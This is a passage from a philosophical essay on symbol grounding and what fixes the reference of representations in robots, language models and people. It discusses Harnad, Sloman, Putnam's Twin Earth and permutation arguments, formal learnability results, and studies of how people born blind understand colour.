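Harnad's proposed solution to his own problem starts with two things that people can do with horses. They can discriminate, or tell whether two views are the same and how alike they are, and they can identify, or give all horses the same name and withhold it from mules.

He proposes iconic representations for discrimination. These are analog copies of the patterns that objects project onto the senses, and the system can compare two of them by laying one over the other. Identification also needs categorical representations, because icons are too numerous and blend into one another. Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever we might confuse with them. A neural network could learn these features from examples and feedback about what the examples are called.

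Names for such categories are the elementary symbols, and the system can combine them to make new ones. If it has learned "horse" and "stripes" in this way, it can define "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes". Someone who knew only the definition could recognize a zebra at first sight. Harnad doesn't think an icon means anything by itself, any more than the image in a camera does, and he says the same of a bare name that a horse triggers. He thinks there is meaning only when the names combine into propositions.

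Coelho Mollo and Millière object that Harnad's proposal grounds representations only in further representations. If "horse" gets its meaning from sensory representations, we still have to explain how those come to be about horses. The objection isn't quite fair, since Harnad says that the last link, from icons to objects, is purely causal. But a causal link brings back the disjunction problem, since a network trained without mules might have learned "horse or mule".

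Harnad thinks that if a symbol system can discriminate, identify and describe all the things its symbols refer to, this capacity fixes what the symbols mean, though he doesn't claim that it guarantees subjective meaning. On this view, what a system does can fix what its symbols mean, provided that it interacts with the objects themselves. But we have to know what the symbols refer to before we can test for this capacity. A system that applies "horse" to realistic models of horses fails the test if the word means "horse" and passes if it means "horse-shaped thing".

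Harnad (2010), in *Symbol Grounding Problem*, describes a machine much like the floor robot. It has two symbols, "go" and "stop", and it goes until it bumps into something. He says such a toy would be grounded, but only trivially, so a real solution needs richer symbols and abilities. That demand is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether a simple robot's bit means "bumper pressed" or "obstacle ahead".

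### Five senses of "grounding"

Part of the trouble is that researchers use "grounding" for several different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five, which differ in what they connect a representation to. For a representation of dogs, they are:

| Sense of "grounding" | What it connects the representation to |
|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | sensory and motor representations, such as how a dog looks |
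| Relational | other words or concepts, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | what two speakers in a conversation both take "dog" to mean |
| Epistemic | facts about dogs in a store of knowledge |

They argue that the objection concerns only the referential sense, because the other senses each connect one representation to another. Facts in a database need meaning as much as words do, and two speakers can share a meaning only if their own states already have one. Relations among words are also not enough, because indefinitely many networks of words could each be coherent, and something else has to determine which one fits our world.

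The elimination is convincing, but it doesn't explain much by itself. They use "referential grounding" to mean whatever makes a representation refer to something in the world. To explain what that is, they turn to causal and historical theories of content, which have their own difficulties in specifying which cause determines a representation's content.

Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the difference between referential and sensorimotor grounding with an imaginary brain implant, the sensorigraph, which records everything a person senses and does from birth. Scientists train a neural network on the recordings of millions of people to predict what comes next, a few seconds at a time. The network's representation of "football" would have connections to kicking, to the look of a pitch and to the sound of the ball. But the network has had no contact with footballs except through recordings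 of other people's experiences. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the network has as much sensorimotor grounding as anything could, and that this doesn't settle whether its representations refer to anything.

They admit that the recordings seem closer to the world than text, but treat this as a difference of degree. The brain also receives only signals, so relying on recordings can't by itself cut the network off from the world. The clearest difference is that a person's movements change what the person senses next, while the network's predictions don't change the recordings.

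Harnad replies in *Vector Grounding?* that the people he is answering are discussing something other than what he meant by grounding. He distinguishes direct grounding, which comes from one's own experience, from indirect grounding, which comes through other people's words. We can learn about many things from descriptions, but only if we have directly grounded enough words, because otherwise definitions only lead us to other words we don't understand.

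### Sloman's tethers

Sloman (2002), in *Getting meaning off the ground*, thinks that Harnad demands far too much contact with the world. He regards symbol grounding as a revival of concept empiricism, the view that we get every simple concept from experience of its instances and define the rest in terms of those. Immanuel Kant objected in 1781 that nobody could have experiences without already having some concepts. For example, nobody could learn "triangle" from seeing triangles without first being able to experience things as laid out in space. Concept empiricism also has trouble explaining how we get the concept "not" and concepts of the unobserved entities in scientific theories.

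Sloman's alternative, which he calls "tethering", refines his view from 1985. Structure mostly determines meaning, and a few connections to the world reduce the remaining ambiguity. In projective geometry, any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. If we swap "point" and "line" throughout, the axioms remain true, so they don't determine which word refers to points and which to lines. Connecting "point" to actual points would settle the meaning of both words.

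We can use the four season symbols that Piantadosi's program learned to count how many interpretations each connection to the world rules out. Suppose we know that the symbols stand for seasons, and that the operation linking them means either "the next season" or "the previous season". The first symbol could be any of the four seasons, and the order could run in either direction, so eight interpretations fit. If we connect one symbol to winter, two interpretations remain. If we then connect the next symbol to spring, only one remains, and the other two symbols stand for summer and autumn though the system has had no contact with either.

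*syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified* makes a similar point with an encyclopaedia in Linear A, a script nobody can read any more. The encyclopaedia is almost useless by itself, but a very short key would let a reader learn a lot about the world from it.

Sloman has a good answer to the demand that each elementary symbol have its own grounding. Harnad lets "zebra" be defined by "horse" and "stripes", without direct contact with zebras, but he requires those two symbols each to have their own connection to the senses. Sloman allows a symbol to have no sensory connection even when it is as basic as any other in the theory.

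However, tethering does not explain what a connection is. Sloman proposes on one slide "attaching (how?)" some of the symbols to things in the world, and causal theories are attempts to answer the question in brackets. He wouldn't accept a historical answer, since he holds that a machine assembled at random would support the same states as one with a long evolution. The calculation about the seasons also relied on limiting what the linking operation could mean. If it could mean any relation, all 24 ways of matching four symbols to four seasons would fit.

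### Gubelmann's attempt to dissolve the problem

Gubelmann argues that neither natural language nor language models have a grounding problem to solve. He begins by distinguishing systems that perform badly because they lack some connection to the world from systems that perform perfectly but still seem to us to be missing something. A different theory of meaning may remove the problem in the second case, but not in the first.

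He traces the problem to the theory that people think in Mentalese, an unconscious inner language. Nobody speaks Mentalese, so there is no practice of using it that could give its symbols meaning. English does have such a practice, because its speakers follow norms that allow them to use "this is a dog" to claim that something is a dog. No norm gives "tkr br drkg" a use. English words seem to need further grounding only if we assume that they get their meaning by corresponding to things.

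Gubelmann argues that language models have nothing to ground, because neural networks contain no symbols of the kind that Mentalese is supposed to have. In his view, the models can infer the norms of language from the patterns that speakers leave in text. Fodor had posited Mentalese to explain why people can produce endlessly many sentences and reason systematically, and in 2024 Gubelmann found no good evidence that the language models of the time had these abilities. He accepts that he would have to reconsider if researchers found good reason to posit such symbols in the models.

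His account explains well why the octopus's messages are English sentences with English meanings, whoever sends them. It is less successful at explaining meaning without appeal to the world. The norm for "this is a dog" is to apply the sentence to dogs, so a relation to dogs is part of the norm. The question of content also arises outside Mentalese. We can ask what the floor robot's bit means, even though nobody thinks the robot has an inner language.

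### When a definition conflicts with a judgement

The Chinese Room shows that defining understanding as running the right program conflicts with the judgement that nothing in the room understands Chinese. In Twin Earth, two people respond in the same way to different liquids, and the judgement that their words refer to different liquids conflicts with functional accounts of meaning. In each case we have to reject either the definition or account, or the judgement, but logic doesn't determine which.

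When a theory of mind conflicts with what he takes to be a fact about minds, Searle rejects the theory. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle answers, expressly without argument, that the study of the mind starts from facts such as people having beliefs and thermostats not having them, and that a theory is false if it denies these facts. Millikan and Neander did the opposite with Swampman, keeping their theories and rejecting the intuition that he has thoughts.

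How much a judgement should count depends partly on how well we can imagine the case. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has more than 10<sup>11</sup> parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A man in a room who used each of them once, at one per second, would need more than 3,000 years to produce a single word or part of a word. That doesn't show that the room would understand anything. But a person who pictures a man with some slips of paper is hardly picturing that system, so we should trust that judgement less than our judgements about familiar things.

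The floor robot is simple enough to picture completely, but people still disagree about it. Searle would group it with the thermostat and credit it with nothing. Sloman would presumably allow its bit a primitive meaning. Anyone who shares Searle's judgement can add conditions to a definition of content until the bit no longer meets them. In reply, people who prefer a simpler definition can say that his judgement was about beliefs, and that a state may have content without being a belief.

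## Cases where the same responses fit different references

The strongest argument that responses alone don't fix content is that two systems, or two interpretations of one system, can agree on every response and still differ in what they are about. How much such a case proves depends on whether "response" means outward behaviour, internal role or long-arm role.

### A gate that could mean "and" or "or"

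Suppose the output of a logic gate is at high voltage only when both its inputs are. Engineers call this an AND gate because they take high to mean "true". If high means "false", the same gate computes OR.

| Inputs → output | If high means true | If high means false |
|---|---|---|
| low, low → low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| low, high → low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
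| high, low → low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| high, high → high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

In the last column, the output is true whenever at least one input is. Sloman pointed out that even if a computer's manual defines 1 as true and 0 as false, the machine's formal operations fit the opposite reading equally well. We can swap what 1 and 0 stand for throughout the computer and reinterpret every gate to match, without changing any voltages. So neither outward behaviour nor internal role is enough to fix meaning, even for logical words, where the role account had seemed strongest. The same swap works for Piantadosi's encoding of "and". If we read K K as false and K as true, his structure means "or".

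Sloman looked for something that would make the two truth values different for the machine itself. Storing sentences doesn't distinguish them, because a machine can store false sentences as well as true ones, each with its marker. Deriving conclusions, as Prolog programs do, doesn't distinguish them either, because we can read a derivation from premises marked 1 to a conclusion marked 1 as preserving truth or, with all the connectives swapped, as preserving falsity.

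He thought a machine that checked its stored sentences would do better, because truth would then correspond to surviving the checks, although checks can contain errors too. One could also drop one of the markers and let a sentence's presence in the store count as one of the values. The two values would then have different roles, but this doesn't seem to show which one is truth, because the store could equally well be a list of refuted claims.

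Sloman found a deeper difference in the satisfaction of desires. Suppose a robot that wants to recharge has stored DOCK IN KITCHEN with a 1, and drives to the kitchen. If plans based on sentences marked 1 generally get the robot what it wants, 1 means true. He admitted that the connection is loose, since other false beliefs can spoil a plan and satisfying one desire may frustrate a more important one. The proposal also requires us to know what the robot wants. But it does settle whether 1 means true or false, using a fact about the kitchen, which belongs to the robot's long-arm role and not to its internal one.

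### Chess, war and the wrong base

Fodor used a similar case, which he got from the philosopher Georges Rey, in a 1978 paper. Rapaport (2015) quotes it in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*. One computer simulates the Six Day War and another simulates a game of chess, yet both go through exactly the same internal steps. If the same procedures can be about either tanks or bishops, they don't determine which. *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (Dennett, 1991) describes Fodor's paper as an attack on AI in general and procedural semantics in particular. Rapaport adds a real case that comes close, a method for analysing X-ray diffraction data that also solves Sudoku puzzles after a few modifications.

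Another of his examples, from the philosopher Michael Rescorla, shows that the difference can affect whether an answer is right. Two machines run the same program to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, but one uses base 10 and the other base 13. Given the numerals 115 and 20, the base-10 machine correctly prints 5. In base 13 the same numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1, so the base-13 machine is wrong if it goes through the same steps and also prints 5.

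These examples refute the internal-role reading only if the machines' symbols have meanings of their own. In the second machine, 115 presumably stands for 187 because its users chose that notation, and nobody thought that internal role fixes derived meaning. A role theorist can also reply that the programs do too little. A machine counting in base 10 would go straight from 9 to 10, while one counting in base 13 would go through three more digits first, so a richer role would show which notation the machine was using. Similarly, a war program that kept track of fuel and prisoners would be much harder to mistake for a chess program.

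### Twin Earth

That reply doesn't work against Twin Earth, because the internal states of the people in it have roles as rich as anyone's. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like ours, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. People on both planets drank the local liquid, washed in it and called it "water". Putnam judged that "water" nevertheless referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

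Human bodies contain a lot of water, so the inhabitants of Twin Earth can't be exact duplicates of people on Earth. Block's version avoids this problem. Teen lives on Earth and has a particle-for-particle duplicate on Twin Earth with the same history of stimulation at the surface of her body. Each is a fan of her own planet's Michael Jackson. Suppose the Michael Jackson on Twin Earth can't strut, and a stuntman does it for him. "Michael Jackson struts" is then true when Teen says it and false when her duplicate does, although nothing in their heads differs in any relevant way.

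If we accept these judgements, neither internal role nor outward behaviour, described as sounds and movements, fixes reference. Long-arm roles avoid this problem, because Teen's use of the name leads back to one man and her duplicate's to another. Success-based accounts have more difficulty with the liquids. Drinking quenches thirst whether the glass contains H₂O or XYZ, so Ramsey's test suggests that the belief "there is water in the glass" meant something like "there is drinkable clear liquid in the glass" on both planets. Anyone who accepts that result has to reject Putnam's judgement.

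Suppose the floor robot also has a twin in another room, and a technician blocks the twin with a padded board at exactly the moments when the first robot runs into a wall. If the first robot's bit means "wall" and the twin's means "board", the same internal role goes with different contents. But "obstacle ahead" is true in both rooms, and we have little reason to give a state of such a simple machine a more specific meaning.

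### Rearranging what the symbols refer to

Unlike Twin Earth, which needs a second planet, Putnam's permutation argument works in a single room. A robot with a richer program than ours could store sentences about the only three things in the room: a wall, a sofa and a dog. The dog is on the sofa, and only the dog moves. We can reinterpret the robot's symbols by replacing each object they apply to with the next one in the circle wall → sofa → dog → wall.

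| Symbol | Original interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| WALL | the wall | the sofa |
| SOFA | the sofa | the dog |
| DOG | the dog | the wall |
| MOVES | true of the dog only | true of the wall only |
| ON | true of the pair (dog, sofa) only | true of the pair (wall, dog) only |

MOVES(DOG) was true because DOG referred to the dog and MOVES was true of the dog. It is still true, because DOG now refers to the wall and MOVES is now true of the wall. We can prove that every other sentence also keeps its truth value:

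- **Simple sentences:** We shifted the things the names refer to and the things the predicates are true of in the same way, and the shift never sends two objects to the same place. A predicate is therefore true of what a name refers to after the shift exactly when it was before. The same goes for pairs.
- **Sentences with "not", "and" or "or":** Their truth values depend only on those of their parts, which haven't changed.
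- **Sentences with "everything" or "something":** To check whether everything moves, we go through the three objects one by one. After the shift we get the same three results in a different order.

Every sentence in the program's language is therefore either true under both interpretations or false under both. Three objects can be arranged in six ways, including the original arrangement, so there are six such interpretations. With ten named objects there would be 3,628,800.

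Button and Walsh (2015) explain in *Structure and Categoricity* that this construction works with any one-to-one matching of objects, even with new objects such as three teaspoons. Putnam applied it to the whole of our language. If we start with an interpretation that makes true everything that ought to be true, rearrange the objects in the world, and shift the reference of every word to match, the new interpretation makes exactly the same sentences true. For example, if there are as many cats as cherries, "cat" could refer to cherries under the new interpretation.

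In 1981 Putnam extended the argument to possible situations. His shifted interpretation makes each sentence true in exactly the same situations as before. This matters for success-based accounts because, if a whole belief has the same success conditions on both interpretations, success can't show which part refers to the cat.

The argument refutes the view that reference depends only on which sentences a system accepts and how it reasons from them. It does not apply to our floor robot, because the robot's one bit has no parts whose references we could rearrange.

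### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman had found a related problem in 1928, when he criticized Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. To define our five symbols purely by their relations to one another, we could replace them with variables. We would then claim that there are three things, a property and a relation, that only the third thing has the property, and that the third thing bears the relation to the second but no other pair is related this way. Any three teaspoons fit this description if any set of teaspoons counts as a property and any set of ordered pairs of teaspoons counts as a relation. So we would have claimed only that the room contains at least three things.

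In *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, David Chalmers applies the objection to the theory that every non-logical word gets its reference from a description. Such a theory would have to use only logical vocabulary, so it would be true of almost any world with the right number of things.

A functional role is more than pure structure in this sense, because it depends on what actually causes what. Three teaspoons don't follow the robot's machine table just because we can pair them with its states. Newman's objection is a problem for the further idea that symbols refer to outside things merely by sharing a pattern with them.

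*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the relations among a network's states can allow unambiguous decoding of what they represent, with decoders that work across different network designs. This shows that the pattern is really in the networks. But someone still has to know what the pattern represents in at least some of them, or have a list of candidates, and Newman's question was how structure could supply either.

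### What true statements can teach

These arguments take the system's sentences as given. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) ask what a system could learn from text, assuming that people mostly assert what is true. They had in mind unit tests, which came up in the debate over Bender and Koller's Java example. In such a test, a programmer might assert that 2+6 equals 8.

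Their learner can test whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. Real text provides far less information, so if the learner can't do something, neither can a system that has only assertions about which expressions have the same value. After a finite number of tests, the learner must give each expression an internal representation. Another program, which can't run tests, must then use two representations and a context to determine whether the expressions have the same value in that context.

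The learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. It goes through all possible strings in order and represents each expression by the position of the first string with the same value, so 2+6 and 8 both get the position of 8.

If values can change with context, success may be impossible. The proof uses short programs that test whether a number *n* is less than M, where M is the same in all the programs but unknown to the learner, and may be infinite. Suppose the learner has asked about numbers up to 1,000, and the test was true each time. M could be 1,001 or infinite. The learner would build the same representations in both cases, although the test is false for *n* = 1,001 if M is 1,001 and true if M is infinite. If the learner asks about more numbers, the same problem arises for larger ones.

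The negative result holds only if the learner must succeed perfectly for every *n*. If *n* can't exceed a million, the learner needs only about twenty questions, because each one can halve the range of possible values. Merrill and colleagues proved nothing about English, and in their main model an expression's value depends on the surrounding text but never on the state of the world. In an appendix they consider text by many authors with different beliefs. If we count two expressions as equal whenever any one author would, even unlimited questions may not settle which expressions have the same value overall.

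Even the positive theorem doesn't show that text can fix reference, mainly because of its definition of success. The learner has to preserve which expressions have the same value, but it doesn't have to find out what that value is. It succeeds with 2+6 and 8 if it represents them as having the same value, even if nothing connects it to the number eight. Its representations would also stay correct if we permuted the values of all the expressions.

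Later work showed that text contains more information about meaning than the negative theorem might suggest. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, begin with speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. If *p*(*xy*) is the probability that a text begins with sentence *x* followed by sentence *y*, then

*x* entails *y* if and only if *p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*).

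Anyone who believes "I have two cats" must also believe "I have a cat", so a speaker who says only what they believe is as likely, after saying the first, to say the second as to repeat the first. If a sentence *y* didn't follow from a sentence *x*, some speakers who believed *x* wouldn't believe *y*, which would make *y* less likely than a repeat of *x*. Speakers who try to be informative and brief require a more complicated equation. Estimating the probabilities by counting would take a corpus of about 10¹⁰ sentences to test four-word sentences and about 10¹⁷ to test ten-word ones, although a language model might be able to extrapolate from less.

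*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried a version of this test on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The test detected entailment well above chance, but on the broad collections of examples the result was the reverse of what the theory predicts. According to the theory, people rarely state what already follows from what they have said, yet the models gave such sentences higher probabilities. Those probabilities may reflect how people actually write. In six collections of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of the sentences examined followed from the ones just before them, while the theory would allow roughly one in 100,000. The models had therefore learned something about which sentences follow from which, but this relation between sentences would stay the same if their references were rearranged.

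Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, prove a different kind of limit, one that also covers approximate success. Let M now be what a speaker means, U the utterance, and C everything else the speaker and listener share, including any earlier conversation. The uncertainty about M that remains after hearing U has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

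Some of an utterance's ambiguity remains even in context, and the rest can be resolved only by the context. The more ambiguity there is in total, the lower the limit on how often anyone can recover the meaning from the utterance alone, however much text they have learned from. Mandarin speakers, for example, often leave out a pronoun that is obvious from the situation. A fifth of about 905,000 short utterances from Chinese television subtitles had no pronoun. Cheng and Cotterell calculated that the intended pronoun could be identified from the utterance alone at most about 93% of the time. Reading off the pronoun where there was one and otherwise guessing "I" was right 85% of the time, and decoders trained on the internal states of six models with up to 14 billion parameters did little better.

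A person who saw only the subtitles would face the same limit, so it doesn't show a defect specific to machines. A model that reads the whole conversation also has part of C. The theorem allows the best possible mapping from internal states to meanings, so it assumes the connection that the permutation argument casts doubt on.

### What else could fix reference

The obvious reply to Putnam is that cats cause us to say "cat" and cherries don't. Putnam answered that this is "just more theory", because the claim that words refer to what causes their use is another set of sentences, and we can reinterpret "causes" along with every other word. *Einleitung [Introduction]* (2025), which introduces a German collection of his essays, describes the resulting regress, in which any theory we add to settle the interpretation has several interpretations itself.

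Many philosophers think this answer fails, and they seem to be right. The causal reply appeals to causation itself, not to people's acceptance of a sentence about it. As Chalmers explains, a constraint from outside a theory works because it is true, whether or not anyone believes it. The wire from the robot's bumper leads to its memory cell even if nobody has a theory of wires. So the permutation argument doesn't refute the long-arm reading, because a rearrangement that sends cats to cherries breaks the causal links between cats and the word "cat". This only shows that causes could help to fix reference. It doesn't settle which cause counts. It also doesn't solve the frog case, because if flies are always small, dark, moving things, the frog's internal state has the same long-arm role under both descriptions.

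Lewis agreed that something outside our theories must help, but he thought it was the naturalness of properties rather than causation. He held that causal links matter only where speakers' beliefs make them relevant, as when we take "Gödel" to refer to whoever is responsible for our use of that name. Some properties, he proposed, are more natural than others, meaning closer to the fundamental properties of physics, and when several candidates fit our theory equally well, a word refers to the most natural one. Philosophers call this reference magnetism. It explains why "gold" refers to the element and not to gold-or-fool's-gold. It also counts against the shifted interpretation of MOVES, which applies to the wall whenever the dog moves.

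Chalmers objects that Lewis's reason for rejecting causation applies to naturalness too. We take "gold" to name a natural kind, so our judgements already explain why the word refers to the element. If naturalness could overrule informed judgements, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and most of us would be wrong about its borders. He allows that naturalness might settle cases that our judgements leave open. For example, someone who has only added small numbers could have been using a function that matches addition for those numbers and gives 5 for all larger ones, but addition is the more natural choice. However, naturalness would be a poor guide to what the robot's bit means, because "high voltage in the memory cell" is closer to physics than "obstacle ahead".

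Chalmers thinks inferential role can be one of the outside constraints, especially for logical and mathematical words, because a word has its role whether or not anyone has a theory about roles. Block's two-factor theory is compatible with the Twin Earth cases because the duplicates differ only in the external factor. On both views, role helps fix meaning but isn't sufficient for words like "cat".

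One can also accept that reference is indeterminate but deny that this does any harm, as several philosophers do for mathematics. Nothing like a causal link connects "27" to one object. Mathematicians can define numbers as sets in different ways, and arithmetic works equally well with any of them. Putnam himself didn't give up on reference. According to *Einleitung [Introduction]*, he held that use and reference are linked within a theory, and that the theory settles what counts as an object.

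This reply has some merit, because a permutation never changes which sentences are true and so never turns a correct belief into a mistake. It is much less convincing about cats and cherries, since we have causal grounds for choosing between them. It also doesn't help with the base-13 machine, because whether 5 is the right answer depends on what the numerals refer to.

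## Studies of blind people's concepts and of dictionaries

If words for sensory qualities got their meaning only from the senses, people born blind couldn't know what "red" means. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke held a view like this. According to *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), he thought a blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow might repeat the fact but take "yellow" to name their texture. By contrast, Sloman suggested in 1985 that a person born blind might mean something not too different from what a sighted person means by colour words, because much of the meaning of these words lies in their links to concepts that both people have, such as "surface", "stripe" and "harmonise".

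### Colour words without colours

In 1978 a researcher named Marmor compared how three groups, one of them blind from early in life, judged how similar colours are. According to The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision*, all three had "extremely similar" ideas about which colours resemble which. The early-blind participants said they had learned this from chance conversations about subjects such as rubies and sunsets, and from advice about what to wear.

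Similarity judgements alone can't show that someone means red by "red". Colours form a circle, with purple joining red to blue. A person who had shifted every colour word one place round the circle would still say that neighbouring words name similar colours. To rule this out, we need links between colour words and something other than colours. Sloman later called such links tethers.

In 2021, Saysani and colleagues tested such links by asking 12 congenitally blind and 20 sighted speakers of New Zealand English to rate nine colour words on 17 seven-point scales, such as cold–hot, unripe–ripe and calm–angry. Someone who used "blue" for red would presumably call blue hot. Van Paridon and Lupyan reanalysed the data in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence* and found that the blind participants agreed with one another less than the sighted ones did (0.35 against 0.49,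 where 1 is perfect agreement), but that the two groups' ratings were very similar. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early-blind people also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

To find out where language carries these associations, van Paridon and Lupyan trained a simple model on a large collection of fiction. The model gave each word a vector based on the words around it, and these vectors predicted both groups' ratings. Removing every sentence that contained both a colour word and a word from one of the scales, such as "the fire was red hot", made no measurable difference. The predictions became much worse when they removed sentences containing words that link the two, such as "snow" for white and cold. This removed 31% of the text, but a different cut that removed 80% hurt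 the predictions less, so having less text doesn't fully explain the loss. The associations seem to depend on indirect connections, which is roughly what Sloman had in mind.

Blind people also understand verbs of seeing. Bedny (2019) describes how the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman asked a woman blind from birth to define twenty of them. She said that noticing something means perceiving and understanding it as well as seeing it, and that you could sit on a rocking chair without noticing its colour. Blind and sighted adults make similar distinctions between staring and peeking, and between a flash and a glow.

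### Elephants, bananas and stop signs

The differences show up when researchers ask about particular things. Kim and colleagues gave 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people of similar age and education the names of 30 animals on cards, in Braille or print. The participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put both in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' counts. They also measured how easy each feature is to put into words, using an index that is higher when sighted people describe their piles in few words and agree on which words to use.

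| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind participants did worst on colour when asked about animals' appearance. For shape, texture, size and height, more than 30% of them gave answers indistinguishable from those of the sighted, but for colour nobody did. If they had learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, which is the easiest to describe.

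Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. About 30% of the blind participants said that elephants have fur, as most land mammals do. The same kind of inference probably explains why 55% of them said that sharks have scales, whereas 75% of sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but the scales are too small to see easily.

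These mistakes don't show that blind people mean something different by "elephant". A person who wrongly believes that elephants have fur must be thinking of elephants, or the belief wouldn't be wrong about them. On a strictly holistic role account, the mistakes would amount to a difference in meaning, but so would any disagreement about elephants.

A 2007 study of fruit and vegetables by Connolly and colleagues gives better evidence of a difference in role. Speed, Poort and colleagues point out in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* that most of the blind participants could name the colours correctly but didn't use colour when sorting the items into groups. They knew that bananas are yellow, but this knowledge had fewer effects on what they did than it would for a sighted person, who can also use it to find the bananas in a shop or to tell that one is unripe.

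Kim, Bedny and others then studied what 20 congenitally blind and 19 sighted people understand about why things have their colours. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, describes the three experiments. Only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, while nearly all the sighted ones did. But both groups thought that two strawberries, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two books. They made similar judgements about invented objects on an imaginary island, such as green gems that the inhabitants used for power. To explain the colours of things like stop signs, about half of each group cited convention and a quarter cited visibility.

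The experiments found that blind participants understood why objects have colours much as everyone else does, but were less likely to know arbitrary facts about colour. This is almost the reverse of the view that Bedny told the National Eye Institute (2021) people have held since Locke, that a blind person could learn such facts but would miss any deeper understanding.

In a 2025 follow-up, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. Both groups gave higher numbers for things like a fairy-tale book, where colour helps to attract children, than for things like an instruction manual. On average, a blind participant's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a separate sighted group, compared with 0.72 for a sighted participant.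 Both groups' estimates closely followed other people's ratings of how much having many colours would help each object serve its purpose (0.82 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted).

Hauptman and colleagues take this to show that blind people infer an object's appearance from what its maker wanted. That is plausible, but blind people may also have heard that fairy-tale books are colourful. Even the text-only version of GPT-4, a language model, gave estimates that correlated at 0.5 with those of both groups. The results from the imaginary island are better evidence of inference, because the researchers made up the objects there and nobody could have heard them described.

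### Colour knowledge in the brain

Quite different internal states might lead blind and sighted people to the same answers. *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (Wang, Men and colleagues, 2020) compared brain activity in the two groups during tasks about the colours of objects. A region near the front of the left temporal lobe represented this knowledge in both groups, but the visual cortex did so only in sighted people.

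A brain region tends to respond less to something similar to what it has just processed. Bottini, Ferraro and colleagues (2018) used this effect in *Different neural networks for conceptual retrieval in sighted and blind*, asking sighted and blind participants to rate how alike two named colours are. When the colours were similar, the response dropped in visual areas in sighted people only, while in blind people it dropped in temporal regions associated with language.

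Blind and sighted people can even differ in which concepts their brains group together. Sighted people can see a rainbow, but people born blind can't perceive one through any sense. *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind* reports that the brains of people born blind represent "rainbow" within the same larger area as abstract concepts like "freedom", although a finer distinction within that area separates objects from other concepts.

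On most functional accounts, a state's location in the brain doesn't matter as long as the state has the right causes and effects. The missing visual response matters more on Harman's version, which makes perceiving red things part of the role of the concept *red*. On that version, a person born blind has at most part of the concept. But a lack of colour memories may not be the only reason the visual cortex differs in people born blind. As *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains, it responds to language in these people, so it has other functions too.

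Like probes, brain scans can find information without showing that anything uses it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex*, came closer to testing whether the information is used by studying 33 stroke patients. All of them could match the word "red" to a red patch. In the scanner, they looked at grey pictures of fruit and vegetables and judged whether each is usually red. Patients with more damage to the nerve fibres between a language region of the temporal lobe and the visual cortex had weaker colour representations in the visual cortex. They also did worse on tests of what colour things are, including one that used no words.

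A correlation among stroke patients is weaker evidence than a deliberate intervention, though Liu and colleagues ruled out several other explanations, such as damage to the early stages of vision. If they are right, sighted people also rely partly on their language system to know that a banana is yellow, and learning from sight differs less from learning from words than Locke supposed.

### One missing sense

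Blind participants lack only sight. They can still hear a dog, smell an orange and, as Locke noted, feel the shape of a statue. Speed and colleagues, whose title refers to "haptic compensation" (touch making up for vision), had 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers rate words for their links to each sense. In a related 2025 study, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, people conveyed words by silent gestures. Blind participants produced fewer gestures than sighted ones for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but not for objects that they do. Similarly, disconnecting a Roomba's light sensor would show that it can detect walls without light, but not that it could do so without its bumper too.

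Colour has no counterpart in touch or hearing, so blind people must learn about it mostly through language. That language comes from people who can see, so a causal chain runs from red things through sighted speakers to a blind listener, who can ask questions and be corrected. This is the kind of indirect link that Sloman thought necessary. Referential accounts can therefore explain why a blind person's "red" refers to red, and functional accounts can explain why the person reasons about red so well.

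The studies do count heavily against concept empiricism. They are less of a problem for Harnad, who requires direct grounding for only some words.

### How many words need grounding

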